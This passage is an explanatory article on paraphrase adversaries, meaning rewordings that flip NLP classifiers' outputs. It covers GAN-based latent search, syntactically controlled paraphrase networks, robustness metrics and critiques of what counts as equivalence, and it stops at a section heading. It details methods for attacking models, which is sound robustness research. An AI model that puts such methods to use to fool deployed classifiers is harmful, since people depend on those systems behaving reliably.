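# Paraphrase adversaries from generative adversarial networks and syntactically controlled paraphrasing

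## What is a paraphrase adversary?

A paraphrase adversary is a grammatical rewording of a text that keeps the meaning but changes a language model's output. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical example. A classifier that sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative correctly labels one of them, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer". It mislabels the sentence when the last phrase is moved to the front to give "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

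The word "adversary" comes from research on image classifiers, where noise too faint for a person to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one. An adversarial example, in the broadest sense, is any input built to make a model fail. Two papers extended the idea to fluent sentences. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched among the continuous vectors from which a generative network produces text, and Iyyer and colleagues trained a network to rewrite a sentence into a chosen syntactic form. Paraphrases can cause failures even without an attacker, because people phrase the same thing in many ways. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, treat each such failure as a bug.

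Most of the experiments use one of a few tasks. In sentiment analysis, the model classifies the opinion in a text as positive or negative. In textual entailment, it classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In question answering, it answers a question, usually from an accompanying passage.

### Same meaning, same answer

Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, and x′ for a rewording of x. Ribeiro and colleagues count x′ as an adversary when two things hold together:

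SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

SemEq equals 1 if the two texts are semantically equivalent and 0 otherwise. The formula does not include the correct answer, so it also holds when a model is wrong on x and right on x′. Experimenters usually exclude such cases by starting only from inputs the model gets right.

The second half of the condition is easy to check by running the model twice. The first half, equivalence, is harder to check. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) defines equivalence as entailment in both directions. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Ann sold the car to Tom" and "Tom bought the car from Ann" entail each other. "Ann sold the red car to Tom" entails "Ann sold a car to Tom", but the second doesn't entail the first because it doesn't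 give the car's colour. Questions are neither true nor false, so the natural reading is that two questions are equivalent if they have the same answers.

Equivalence is much stricter than similarity. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) note that a question asking for p in 24 = 2p looks almost identical to one asking for p in 24 = 3p, so any measure of similarity will score the pair highly, yet the answers differ. Their test for equivalence has five requirements: the two prompts must entail each other, and the new one must add nothing, omit nothing essential, keep the meaning and leave the correct answer unchanged. Mutual entailment ought to cover most of the others, but a language model does the checking, and listing them separately probably helps it.

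Even the film-review example does not fully meet this standard. It changes "a child" to "the child", so a remark about children in general may now be about one particular child. But the sentiment is clearly the same, so the label, which is the correct answer to the task, does not change.

A rewrite can preserve a sentence's label without being equivalent to it, or the reverse. If the restaurant review "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" is shortened to "The soup was cold", both versions are negative, but they are not equivalent because the second omits the waiter. If the task is to sort emails into formal and casual, "I am unable to attend" and "I can't make it" mean the same thing but have different correct labels. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar case, in which changing "why" to "wherefore" moves a passage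 from Modern to Early Modern English. Such tasks are unusual. When the correct answer depends only on meaning, equivalence guarantees label preservation but the reverse does not hold, so label preservation is the weaker condition.

The early papers relied on the weaker one. Iyyer and colleagues define an adversarial example through "label-preserving modifications". Zhao and colleagues' formal condition requires only a changed prediction at the smallest possible distance in the vector space, and uses closeness there as a proxy for sameness of meaning. In one of their entailment examples, the premise is that a man in blue jean shorts is grilling, and the hypothesis, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts it. Their method changes the hypothesis to "The man is walking by the dog", and a classifier switches from contradiction to entailment. The new prediction is wrong, since a man at a grill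 is not walking past anything. But walking by a dog does not mean the same thing as walking a dog, so this is not a paraphrase adversary in the strict sense.

A rewording should also be both grammatical and natural, which are separate requirements. Morris and colleagues illustrate them with Shakespeare. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" is ungrammatical but clear. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning, but a reader would suspect that someone had altered it. How much suspicion a sentence raises depends on where it appears, since wording that passes in a small child's homework may stand out in an academic paper. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) likewise separates naturalness, which covers suspicion, grammar and clarity, from whether people still choose the right label. Naturalness matters because a failure on a sentence no user would write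 reveals little about ordinary use.

### Two ways to be wrong

A model is invariant over a set of equivalent inputs if it gives the same output for all of them. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly separates this from correctness, since an invariable model gives the same answer to the same question whether or not that answer is correct. A classifier that outputs "positive" for every English sentence is invariant but useless, so a good model must also change its output when the correct answer changes.

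Take an input that the model gets right, and edit it. There are four possible results.

| | Output stays the same | Output changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer stays the same** | Invariance, as it should be | Oversensitivity: the model is now wrong |
| **Correct answer changes** | Over-invariance: the model is now wrong | A change was due, though the new output may still be wrong |

Paraphrase adversaries belong in the top right cell, which also contains edits that preserve the label but change the meaning, like the shortened restaurant review.

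Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, drew this contrast for text early on, calling models "overly sensitive" or "overly stable". Their example of the second is a model that treats a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 as equivalent to one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. To exploit this weakness, they added to the passage a sentence that shared many words with the question but did not answer it. Across sixteen question-answering systems, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%.

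The formal definitions come from image research. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) presented different images to which one network assigned identical probabilities across all 1,000 classes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then defined both errors using a hypothetical oracle O that always gives the true label. If a model f classifies x correctly and x′ is an altered version of x, oversensitivity means f(x′) ≠ f(x) although O(x′) = O(x), and over-invariance means f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x).

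Over-invariance persists in recent models. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 programming problems and swapped a decisive word in each, such as "max" for "min". They gave the altered problems to six 2025 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran the resulting code on the tests for the original problems. Code that still passed solved the original problem instead of the altered one. With the original function name left in place, only 54% of the programs failed those tests and were counted as adapted. Even that figure is probably too high, because about 8–15% of the problems go unsolved without any edit. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same failure using 25 famous logic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The best of the eleven models they tested were close to perfect on the originals but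 did much worse on the variants, often repeating the stock solution.

### Why text has no invisible noise

An image is a grid of numbers, and adding a tiny amount to each one leaves the picture looking the same to a person. An attacker can therefore cap the total change, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, at a small ε and assume the true label is unchanged. Text can't be changed by such tiny amounts, because there is no word a thousandth of the way from "good" to "bad". As Morris and colleagues observe, two different strings of text are never entirely indistinguishable. The size of an edit also reveals little about its effect. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while moving half the words around may preserve it.

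The closest thing to invisible noise in text exploits how computers encode characters. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) lists 68 text edits, including look-alike letters and zero-width characters. These two edits leave the page looking the same, or nearly the same, but change the tokens (the chunks of text) that the model receives. They can be useful for testing, but they don't change the wording.

Jia and Liang call paraphrase the direct analogue of image noise, and add that good paraphrases are hard to generate because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. In Liang and colleagues' comparison of the two cases, a text x′ must be equivalent to the original rather than within a set distance of it, and must be coherent language rather than a valid image. Equivalence is less convenient to check, because a computer can calculate the distance between two images exactly, whereas a person or program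 has to judge whether two sentences are equivalent, and judges disagree.

A small distance does not guarantee the same label for images either. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. They also proved that building a distance measure that always agrees with the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

Some attacks on text models reword a whole sentence. Others misspell words, replace them with synonyms, or insert or delete them. Ribeiro and colleagues compare two attacks on a question that begins "What has been the result". Changing "has" to "haL" fools a question-answering model, but people are unlikely to write the question that way. Contracting the opening to "What's been" produces the same wrong answer and still reads naturally. Synonym swaps usually produce real words, but the words don't always make sense in context. For example,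 one attack that Morris and colleagues examined turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction".

Rewording a whole sentence can change any number of words, as well as word order and clause structure, which a synonym swap leaves alone. It is also harder to check for lost meaning, because a judge has to compare whole sentences instead of considering a single swapped word. Iyyer and colleagues themselves worry that paraphrases may lose clauses or negations. One of their published adversaries rewords a review that calls a film "moody, heartbreaking" and drops both adjectives.

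### Counting adversaries

Papers on paraphrase adversaries often report three measures. The broken rate, from Iyyer and colleagues, is the share of all test examples for which the model gets the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong. Validity is the share of adversaries that human judges find acceptable. Iyyer and colleagues asked crowd workers to label adversaries and compared those labels with the original ones, so their validity figure measures label preservation, not equivalence. Attack success rate, as Sharma and colleagues define it, is the number of adversaries that an equivalence judge has accepted, divided by the number of examples the model originally got right.

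Here is an invented experiment with ten sentences, several paraphrases of each, and one adversary kept for every sentence that has any.

| Sentences | Original correct? | Some paraphrase wrong? | Adversary keeps the label? | Adversary equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Yes | No | – | – |
| 5–6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: a clause is missing |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | No: "not" is missing | No |
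| 9–10 | No | – | – | – |

Sentences 5 to 8 are broken, so the broken rate is 4/10, or 40%. People keep the original label for three of the four adversaries, so validity is 75%. Validity would be 50% if people had judged equivalence instead. The attack success rate is 2/8, or 25%. Any of these figures could truthfully appear in a headline, but it would be a mistake to compare one study's 40% broken rate with another's 25% attack success rate.

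An adversary needs only one paraphrase to cause an error, so its chance of success grows with the number it tries. Suppose each paraphrase of a correctly classified sentence had a 5% chance of causing an error, independently of the others. With ten paraphrases, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The model is then 95% reliable on an ordinary rewording but about 60% reliable against the worst of ten. Researchers call the first average-case robustness and the second worst-case robustness.

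Overall accuracy can hide the problem, because a rewording may correct some answers while breaking others. Tran reports that one edit, swapping easily confused words, barely changed any model's overall accuracy, although about fifty of each model's answers changed.

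## How does a generative adversarial network find a sentence that changes a model's output?

Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, but vectors (lists of numbers) can, so Zhao and colleagues search a space of possible vectors, called the latent space. They turn a sentence into a vector, change the numbers slightly, turn the result back into a sentence and check whether the classifier's prediction has changed. The search uses only the classifier's predictions, so it also works on a system whose internal weights are secret.

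Most of the work goes into building the networks that translate between vectors and sentences. Zhao and colleagues also built a simpler version for images, which uses most of the same ideas.

### The generator and the critic

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers and outputs an artificial example, such as an image. The critic C scores both real and artificial examples. Training adjusts the critic so that real examples score higher than artificial ones, and the generator so that its outputs score higher. If training goes well, the outputs come to resemble the training data, and almost any z produces a plausible example.

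The first GANs were hard to train, partly because of how they measured the gap between real and artificial examples. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the problem with two vertical lines. The real data lie evenly along the line x = 0, and the generator's outputs lie along the line x = θ. Training should move θ to 0. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure behind the original GANs, equals log 2 for every θ other than 0, however close the lines are, so it doesn't indicate which way to move θ. The paper instead uses the Wasserstein-1, or earth-mover, distance. This treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work, amount times distance, needed to turn one pile into the other. For the two lines it equals |θ|, which shrinks steadily as they approach each other.

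Nobody can compare every possible way of moving the earth, but there is an equivalent formula:

W = max over f of ( E[f(real)] − E[f(artificial)] )

E stands for the average. The function f must be 1-Lipschitz, which means that its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between those points: |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ ‖a − b‖. In the two-line example with θ above 0, the function f(x, y) = −x scores the real points at 0 and the artificial ones at −θ. The gap is θ, which equals the distance between the lines. Without the limit on steepness, f(x, y) = −1000x would give a gap of 1000θ, and the gap would have no maximum.

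The critic is a network that approximates the best f. Zhao and colleagues write the whole training objective as

min over G, max over C of ( E[C(x)] − E[C(G(z))] )

Their formula leaves out the Lipschitz condition, although the objective makes little sense without it. Arjovsky and colleagues imposed it by clipping every weight of the critic to a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, which they admitted was a "clearly terrible way" to do it. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced the clipping with a penalty on the critic's gradient. Zhao and colleagues used similar procedures to train their image networks.

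### The inverter

A GAN runs in one direction, from vector to example. To attack a particular input x, the searcher needs to know which z would generate it. Zhao and colleagues train another network, the inverter I, to answer this. Its loss has two terms:

E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ E‖I(G(z)) − z‖

The first term is the distance between a real example and the result of inverting and then regenerating it. The second is the distance between a random vector and the result of generating an example from it and then inverting that example. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) compare this with CycleGAN, an image system that uses a similar loss to make two networks undo each other. Unlike CycleGAN, Zhao and colleagues' method finishes training the generator before training the inverter.

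They can now define the adversary:

x* = G(z*), where z* is the vector z̃ closest to I(x) such that f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x)

Here f is the classifier under attack. The method starts from the vector that represents the input, finds the nearest vector that decodes to a sentence that f classifies differently, and outputs that sentence.

A toy example in the paper shows why this should give natural results. The data lie on a curve, and the classifier's boundary is a horizontal line that the curve crosses. The closest point on the other side of the boundary is straight above the input, but it is off the curve, where no real data occur. The latent search moves along the curve instead and returns a point that could have come from the data. With handwritten digits, the search changes the strokes of a digit instead of adding noise. For instance, one classifier labeled a "5" with a dimmer vertical stroke as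 a "3".

The search starts from the vector the inverter produces for the input sentence. If that vector decodes to a different sentence, the search starts near the wrong sentence. The definition of an adversary compares the model's prediction on each decoded candidate with its prediction on the original input, so a bad reconstruction could count as an adversary with a distance near 0. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the inverter's accuracy matters, and found that adjusting its output for each input, with the GAN held fixed, improved the adversaries.

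### Why text needs an autoencoder

A GAN learns from the critic's gradient, which indicates how a slight change to each number in the generator's output would change the critic's score. The generator can make that kind of change to an image but not to a sentence, because a word can't change slightly.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (the first author is a different Zhao), avoid the problem by keeping the GAN away from words. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses a sentence into a vector of numbers, called its code, and a decoder rebuilds the sentence from the code. The GAN then learns to produce codes instead of sentences. Each round of training has three steps:

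1. The encoder and decoder practise rebuilding real sentences.
2. The critic practises telling the codes of real sentences from the generator's codes.
3. The encoder and generator change so that the two kinds of code become harder to tell apart.

The generator in an adversarially regularised autoencoder learns the distribution that the codes are pushed towards, whereas the earlier adversarial autoencoder uses a fixed one, such as a normal distribution. Zhao, Kim and colleagues found that the earlier version kept producing the same few sentences. They tested this by training a language model on each system's output and measuring its perplexity on real text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The perplexity was 82 with the learned distribution and 980 with the fixed one.

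Zhao, Dua and Singh add their inverter to this system. The encoder turns an English sentence into a code of 300 numbers, and the inverter maps the code to a latent vector z of 100 numbers. In the other direction, the generator turns z into a code and the decoder turns the code into a sentence. The first term of the inverter's loss now compares codes instead of images, and the second uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the inverted vectors with the random ones. The researchers train the system on sentences of up to ten words from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a standard collection for textual entailment. Most of its sentences describe everyday scenes, such as dogs running on a beach.

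The latent space is continuous, but the decoded sentences are discrete. As z moves, the sentence stays the same for a while and then changes by at least one word. Zhao, Kim and colleagues published several examples of sentences decoded along paths between two random points. One path starts with a sentence about a man on a corner, passes through "A lady is outside on a racetrack" and reaches a sentence about a crowd outdoors in a city, which appears three times in a row. A very small step in the latent space therefore often leaves the sentence unchanged, and the first step that changes it may replace its subject.

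### Two ways to search

No formula gives the nearest vector that changes the prediction, so Zhao and colleagues search for it by trial and error. Their first algorithm, iterative stochastic search, draws N random vectors at a distance between 0 and Δr from the starting point, decodes each one and queries the classifier. If no prediction changes, it draws N more between Δr and 2Δr, and continues outwards until a batch contains at least one vector that changes the prediction. It then returns the closest such vector. For text they set N to 100 and Δr to 0.01, so finding an adversary at a distance of 0.40 would take 40 batches, or 4,000 queries.

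The second algorithm, hybrid shrinking search, starts with a wide range of distances and works inwards. When a batch contains a hit (a vector that changes the prediction), the nearest hit becomes the new outer limit and the inner limit returns to 0. When a batch has no hits, the inner limit moves halfway towards the outer one. The first phase ends when the range is narrower than Δr. The example below uses invented distances and starts with a range of 0 to 1.

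| Batch | Range sampled | Nearest hit | Next range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.62 | 0 to 0.62 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.62 | None | 0.31 to 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.31 to 0.62 | 0.40 | 0 to 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.40 | None | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 to 0.40 | None | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.30 to 0.40 | None | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.35 to 0.40 | None | 0.375 to 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.375 to 0.40 | None | 0.3875 to 0.40 |
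| 9 | 0.3875 to 0.40 | None | Narrower than 0.01, so stop |

Batch 2 missed the vector at 0.40 even though it was in range. A hundred random draws in a 100-dimensional space can easily miss a vector, so an empty batch doesn't show that its range is empty. The algorithm therefore goes back to 0 after every hit.

A second phase then searches inwards from the best hit in steps of Δr, first from 0.40 to 0.39, then from 0.39 to 0.38. It stops after a set number of empty batches in a row. If the limit is five and the first five batches are empty, the search returns the adversary at 0.40 after 14 batches in total, or 1,400 queries, compared with 4,000 for the outward search. Wiyatno and colleagues report an actual reduction of about a factor of four, with similar results.

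Neither algorithm is certain to find the nearest adversary, so the distance it reports is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one. The first version of the paper says the outward search will always find some adversary, because the loop keeps widening the range and stops only when the prediction changes.

### What the search found

Zhao and colleagues attacked three entailment classifiers. The simplest averages the word vectors in each sentence, ignoring word order. The second uses an LSTM, a network that reads the words in sequence. The third, a TreeLSTM, also uses the grammatical structure of each sentence and was among the best systems of its time. The search changed only the hypothesis, not the premise.

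For each adversary, they measured Δz, its distance from the starting vector, and averaged it over 1,260 test sentences.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average Δz |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | 62.0% | 0.12 |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 |

The search had to go farther to change the output of more accurate classifiers. The first version of the paper gives the same order but puts the TreeLSTM's distance at 0.17, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Accuracy also rose with average Δz across 80 classifiers of handwritten digits that differed in size, training data and other settings. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the distance can help estimate a classifier's accuracy without labelled test data.

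They also ran a small pilot study with people, using 20 premise–hypothesis pairs and adversaries against the LSTM and the TreeLSTM. Each question got four responses. People judged 86% of the LSTM's adversaries grammatical and 81% similar to the original. For the TreeLSTM, the figures were 78% and 58%. With so few pairs, differences of a few points are not meaningful, but the drop in similarity from 81% to 58% fits the TreeLSTM's larger latent distances. The study also asked people only whether the sentences were similar, not whether they were equivalent.

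The third experiment tested Google Translate's English-to-German translations as of October 15, 2017. A change is harder to define for a translation than for a class label, so Zhao and colleagues wrote probing functions, tests that a translation either passes or fails. They then searched for a nearby English sentence whose translation passed. One probing function tested for the German word "stehen" ("stand"). The search turned "People sitting on the floor" into "People standing on the field", which Google translated correctly. This reveals no fault in the system, and Zhao and colleagues suggest only that such pairs could help people learn a language.

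Another probe looked for English sentences with two verbs, one of which was missing from the German translation. It found "People sitting in a living room eating", whose translation left out the eating. In a similar case, "She is cooking dressed for a wedding" was translated into the German for "She cooks for a wedding". These are real errors because each translation fails to match its own source, whether or not the search kept the meaning of the sentence it started from. Keeping that meaning matters a great deal with a classifier, because the supposed error is that its prediction changed when it should not have.

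### Close in the latent space, far apart in meaning

Zhao and colleagues describe their altered sentences as grammatical and "semantically close" to the originals. The paper prints ten examples, five for each of two sentences. From "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", the search produced sentences about a man playing an electric guitar, an acoustic guitar and an accordion, then "playing with an electronic device" and finally "playing with an elephant". From "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach", it produced sentences about dogs on a grassy field, a path, a hill and a trail. All ten are fluent and resemble their originals, but none is equivalent. The closest, about the man playing an electric guitar, follows from the original but omits the stage.

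A classifier may well give some of these sentences a new label, and the new label might be correct. One of the paper's entailment examples has the premise "The man walks among the large trees" and the hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods". The correct label is neutral, since a man among trees may or may not be lost. The search against the TreeLSTM changed the hypothesis to "The man is lost in a bed", and the prediction changed to contradiction. A man who is walking among trees is not in a bed, so the new prediction is correct, although the paper presents the example as an adversary.

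Other cases are less clear. For a premise about a man at a grill, the search against the TreeLSTM changed the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog" to "A man is winning a race", and the prediction went from contradiction to neutral. Most people would probably still say contradiction, assuming the premise and the new hypothesis describe the same man at the same moment. But the two hypotheses have almost nothing in common except a man, so the example doesn't show how the classifier handles rewording.

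The method sometimes succeeds. Against the LSTM, it reworded the same hypothesis as "The person is walking a dog", and the prediction changed from contradiction to entailment. The new sentence drops two details (that the person is a man and that the dog is his), but it is still plainly false of a man at a grill. The printed example closest to a paraphrase is "The man is lost at the woods", which has only a wrong preposition. Oddly, the paper lists the word-averaging classifier's prediction for that sentence as changing from contradiction to neutral, which would mean that the rewording corrected an error.

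The pilot study gives some evidence of how often the new prediction is correct. It asked people which label they would give to each adversary, and the first version of the paper reports how often they chose the label that the classifier had switched to. They did so for 37% of the LSTM's adversaries and 58% of those for the TreeLSTM, the better classifier. By their judgment, more than half of the changes in the TreeLSTM's predictions were not errors. The result was similar for digits, where people agreed with the new prediction 17% of the time for a weak classifier and 59% of the time for a strong one. The samples are tiny, but one would expect people to agree more often with a better classifier, because it is closer to one that never makes a mistake. With a perfect classifier, the search would widen until it reached a sentence with a different correct label, and would then report the correct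 prediction as an adversary.

### Why nearby vectors need not be paraphrases

None of the networks trains on pairs of sentences known to mean the same thing. The decoder learns to rebuild each sentence from its code, and the GAN learns which codes are typical. Neither task requires paraphrases to have codes that are close together.

Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, prove a result of this kind for the adversarial autoencoder with a fixed distribution. Suppose there are n training sentences and n points in the latent space, and the encoder must assign one point to each sentence. If the encoder is powerful enough to produce any assignment, then every assignment, random or sensible, lets the decoder do equally well, because the training objective treats the sentences as n different symbols, with no information about which ones are alike.

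They confirmed this with artificial data. They took five random strings of 50 zeros and ones and made 100 noisy copies of each by flipping each digit with a probability of 0.2, which gave five obvious clusters. The autoencoder learned to rebuild all 500 strings perfectly, but it mixed the clusters together in its latent space. They fixed this by corrupting each string before encoding it and training the decoder to recover the original. The autoencoder then placed similar strings near one another, because the corrupted copy of one string often resembles its neighbours.

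The proof does not apply directly to Zhao, Dua and Singh's system, which learns its distribution and uses networks of limited power. Their latent space is clearly not random, since the system replaced a guitar with another instrument, an accordion. Zhao, Kim and colleagues also found that sentences differing by at most five word edits tend to have similar codes, much more so than in an ordinary autoencoder. But similar wording does not guarantee similar meaning, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence. The denoising remedy has the same limitation, since for text it works by deleting random words, which can include "not".

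Directions in this space also seem to correspond to changes of content. Zhao, Kim and colleagues took the average vector for sentences with a given main verb, subtracted it from a sentence's vector and added the average for another verb. When the new verb was "walking", at least one of 100 sentences decoded from the shifted vector had it as the main verb in 85% of cases. Changing the subject to "man" worked in 92% of cases. This is useful for editing a sentence's content but a problem for paraphrasing, because a step in an arbitrary direction may well change what happens in the sentence.

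### What the distance can measure

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and reply that their method implicitly assumes that a small enough perturbation keeps an example in its class. Attacks that add noise to images make the same assumption, but they usually stay within a preset limit ε. The latent search has no such limit. It continues until it finds an adversary, and Δz only measures how far it went. So the assumption may hold for the adversaries closest to their originals, but the search can continue past the point where the assumption fails.

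The search could discard every adversary whose Δz is longer than some limit, but it is hard to know where to set that limit. A random vector of 100 numbers from the standard normal distribution has a length of about 10. If the latent vectors follow that distribution, as they do in Zhao, Kim and colleagues' autoencoder, an average Δz of 0.26 is under 3% of a typical vector's length. Even with perturbations this small, people found only 58% of the resulting TreeLSTM adversaries similar to the originals. Swapping "electric" for "acoustic" may also take a shorter step than moving a clause, in which case no limit would separate changes of meaning from changes of wording. The search would still need a separate check that the adversary means the same as the original.

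The distance is more useful for comparing classifiers. If every classifier is tested with the same sentences and the same generator, a larger average Δz means that the search had to make bigger changes before the prediction changed. This is meaningful even if the sentences generated during the search are not paraphrases. A classifier that changes its answer when one preposition is swapped is probably relying on something other than meaning, and results from three entailment classifiers and 80 digit classifiers suggest that classifiers whose predictions change more easily also tend to be less accurate.

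But a large distance is not always good. A classifier that answers "neutral" to everything would never change its prediction, so the outward search would run forever and the distance would be infinite. Δz would rank this classifier as the most robust, even though it is over-invariant. Δz measures how far the search must go to change a classifier's prediction, and it tracks accuracy only among classifiers that have already learned to change their predictions in response to relevant changes in the input. The values also depend on the particular GAN, so a distance of 0.26 in one latent space is not comparable to 0.26 in another.

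## How does a syntactically controlled paraphrase network make an adversary?

Zhao and colleagues' latent search uses networks trained on single sentences, so nothing in the training links a sentence to its paraphrases. Iyyer and colleagues instead train their syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) on pairs of paraphrases. The SCPN takes a sentence and a target grammatical structure, and rewrites the sentence to fit. To find adversaries, they rewrite each test sentence in several structures and check whether a classifier gets any of the results wrong.

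*Paraphrase generation* (Iyyer, 2020), a lecture for students, gives two examples of paraphrases that change a classifier's prediction. A sentiment classifier correctly labels "I'd have to say the star and director are the big problems here" as negative, but labels the paraphrase "By the way, you know, the star and director are the big problems" as positive. In the second example, an entailment problem, both sentences say that a man is standing in the water at the base of a waterfall. When SCPN changes the first to "The man, at the base of the waterfall, is standing in the water", the entailment classifier's prediction changes from entailment to neutral.

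### Paraphrases by back-translation

No public collection had enough paraphrases of whole sentences to train such a network. Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *ParaNMT-50M*, built one using back-translation. They started from CzEng, a corpus of more than 51 million English sentences with their Czech counterparts, many of them from film subtitles. They translated the Czech side into English with a neural translation system and paired each result with the English sentence already in the corpus. Both English sentences correspond to the same Czech one, so they should mean roughly the same thing. Iyyer's lecture shows a Czech question that links "are you sure that's not a topic for you to discuss with your priest" to "isn't that more a topic for your priest".

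They had no linguistic reason for choosing Czech. *Learning Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings from Back-Translated Bitext* (2017) had already tried the method with Czech, French and German, and Wieting and Gimpel report that the language made little difference. The type of text mattered more. Sentences from the European Parliament average 26 words and repeat the same few structures. CzEng sentences average 13 words, which makes them easier to translate well, and their structures are the most varied of the four sources compared. A network needs that variety to learn many ways of building a sentence.

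The pairs are noisy. Wieting and Gimpel sorted them into five bands by an automatic similarity score, and two experts rated 100 pairs from each band. The top rating meant that the two sentences had the same meaning apart from unimportant details. In the most similar band, 86 pairs got that rating. Only 2 did in the least similar band, where many of the sentences had been wrongly matched in the corpus. If the bands are weighted by size, a little over half of the collection, or nearly 30 million pairs, would get the top rating. Many of the other pairs lose or alter something important, so a network trained on the collection may learn to do the same.

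### From "She drove home." to a template

The network also needs a description of the target structure. Iyyer and colleagues use a constituency parse, which divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones. "She drove home." is a sentence (S) made up of a noun phrase (NP), "She", a verb phrase (VP), "drove home", and a full stop. The verb phrase contains a past-tense verb (VBD) and another noun phrase, which consists of the noun (NN) "home". "She" is a pronoun (PRP). To linearise the parse, they write it on one line with brackets and leave out the words:

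(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))

A parse template keeps only the top two levels, which are S and the parts directly below it:

S → NP VP .

This leaves most of the structure open. "The old dog by the gate had been barking since noon." has the same template, although it is much longer and has a different verb form. A template such as `S → PP , NP VP .` is more specific because it puts a prepositional phrase (PP) at the front. It produced "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

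In his lecture, Iyyer mentions an earlier attempt that labelled pairs with hand-written rules, such as "active to passive". The rules were easy to write but covered too little variety. With automatic parsing, the possible changes don't have to be listed in advance. For a pair of sentences s₁ and s₂, the network receives s₁ and the parse of s₂, and learns to produce s₂. Any change of structure that occurred in translation becomes a training example. The labels contain some errors, partly because the corpus was so large that the researchers chose a faster but less accurate version of the parser.

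They also train the network on every pair in reverse, from s₂ and p₁ to s₁. Otherwise all its target outputs would be machine translations, and it would learn the translation system's characteristic patterns.

### The paraphrase network

SCPN has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the new sentence one piece at a time. The encoder is an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and produces a vector for each word or part of a word. At step t the decoder computes

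h_t = LSTM([w_{t−1}; a_t; z_t])

The semicolons join three vectors into one. The vector w_{t−1} represents the previous output word, a_t summarises the source sentence and z_t summarises the target parse. The network uses the result, h_t, to predict the next word. An ordinary paraphrasing network of this kind would have only w_{t−1} and a_t, so z_t controls the syntax.

Both summaries use attention, which is a weighted average whose weights change at every step. For the parse, another LSTM produces a vector q_i for each symbol of the linearised parse. The decoder scores each symbol as h_{t−1}ᵀWq_i, where W is a matrix of learned numbers, and converts the scores into weights α_i that add up to 1. Then

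z_t = Σ α_i q_i

A linearised parse can be hundreds of symbols long, which is a lot to compress into one fixed vector. Attention lets the decoder give most of the weight to the prepositional phrase while writing "in watching the child suffer", then shift it to the rest of the sentence. The decoder can also copy words from the source.

To test the effect of the parse, Iyyer and colleagues trained a version without the parse input z_t. Its outputs had the same template as the input 38.6% of the time and often changed only a few words. This suggests that a network trained on paraphrases without syntactic control tends to keep the input's structure.

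### A second network for the full parse

A template is much easier for a user to supply than a full parse, which fixes the position and type of every word in a sentence that does not exist yet. But when the researchers gave SCPN templates instead of full parses, it often lost the meaning of the input and produced short, formulaic sentences. It seemed to rely on the full parse to determine the output's length and the order of its clauses.

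They therefore trained another network, the parse generator, to expand templates into full parses. It has the same architecture as SCPN but works on parses instead of sentences. Its input is the parse of the source sentence and the target template, and its output is a full parse that fits the template. The two networks train separately and run one after the other:

1. The parser produces a parse of the source sentence.
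2. The parse generator combines this parse with the template to produce a full target parse.
3. SCPN rewrites the source sentence to fit the target parse.

The parse generator never receives the words of the sentence, so it can detect that the source has three clauses but not which one contains the main point. It may therefore produce a parse with no place for that clause.

### Twenty templates and two filters

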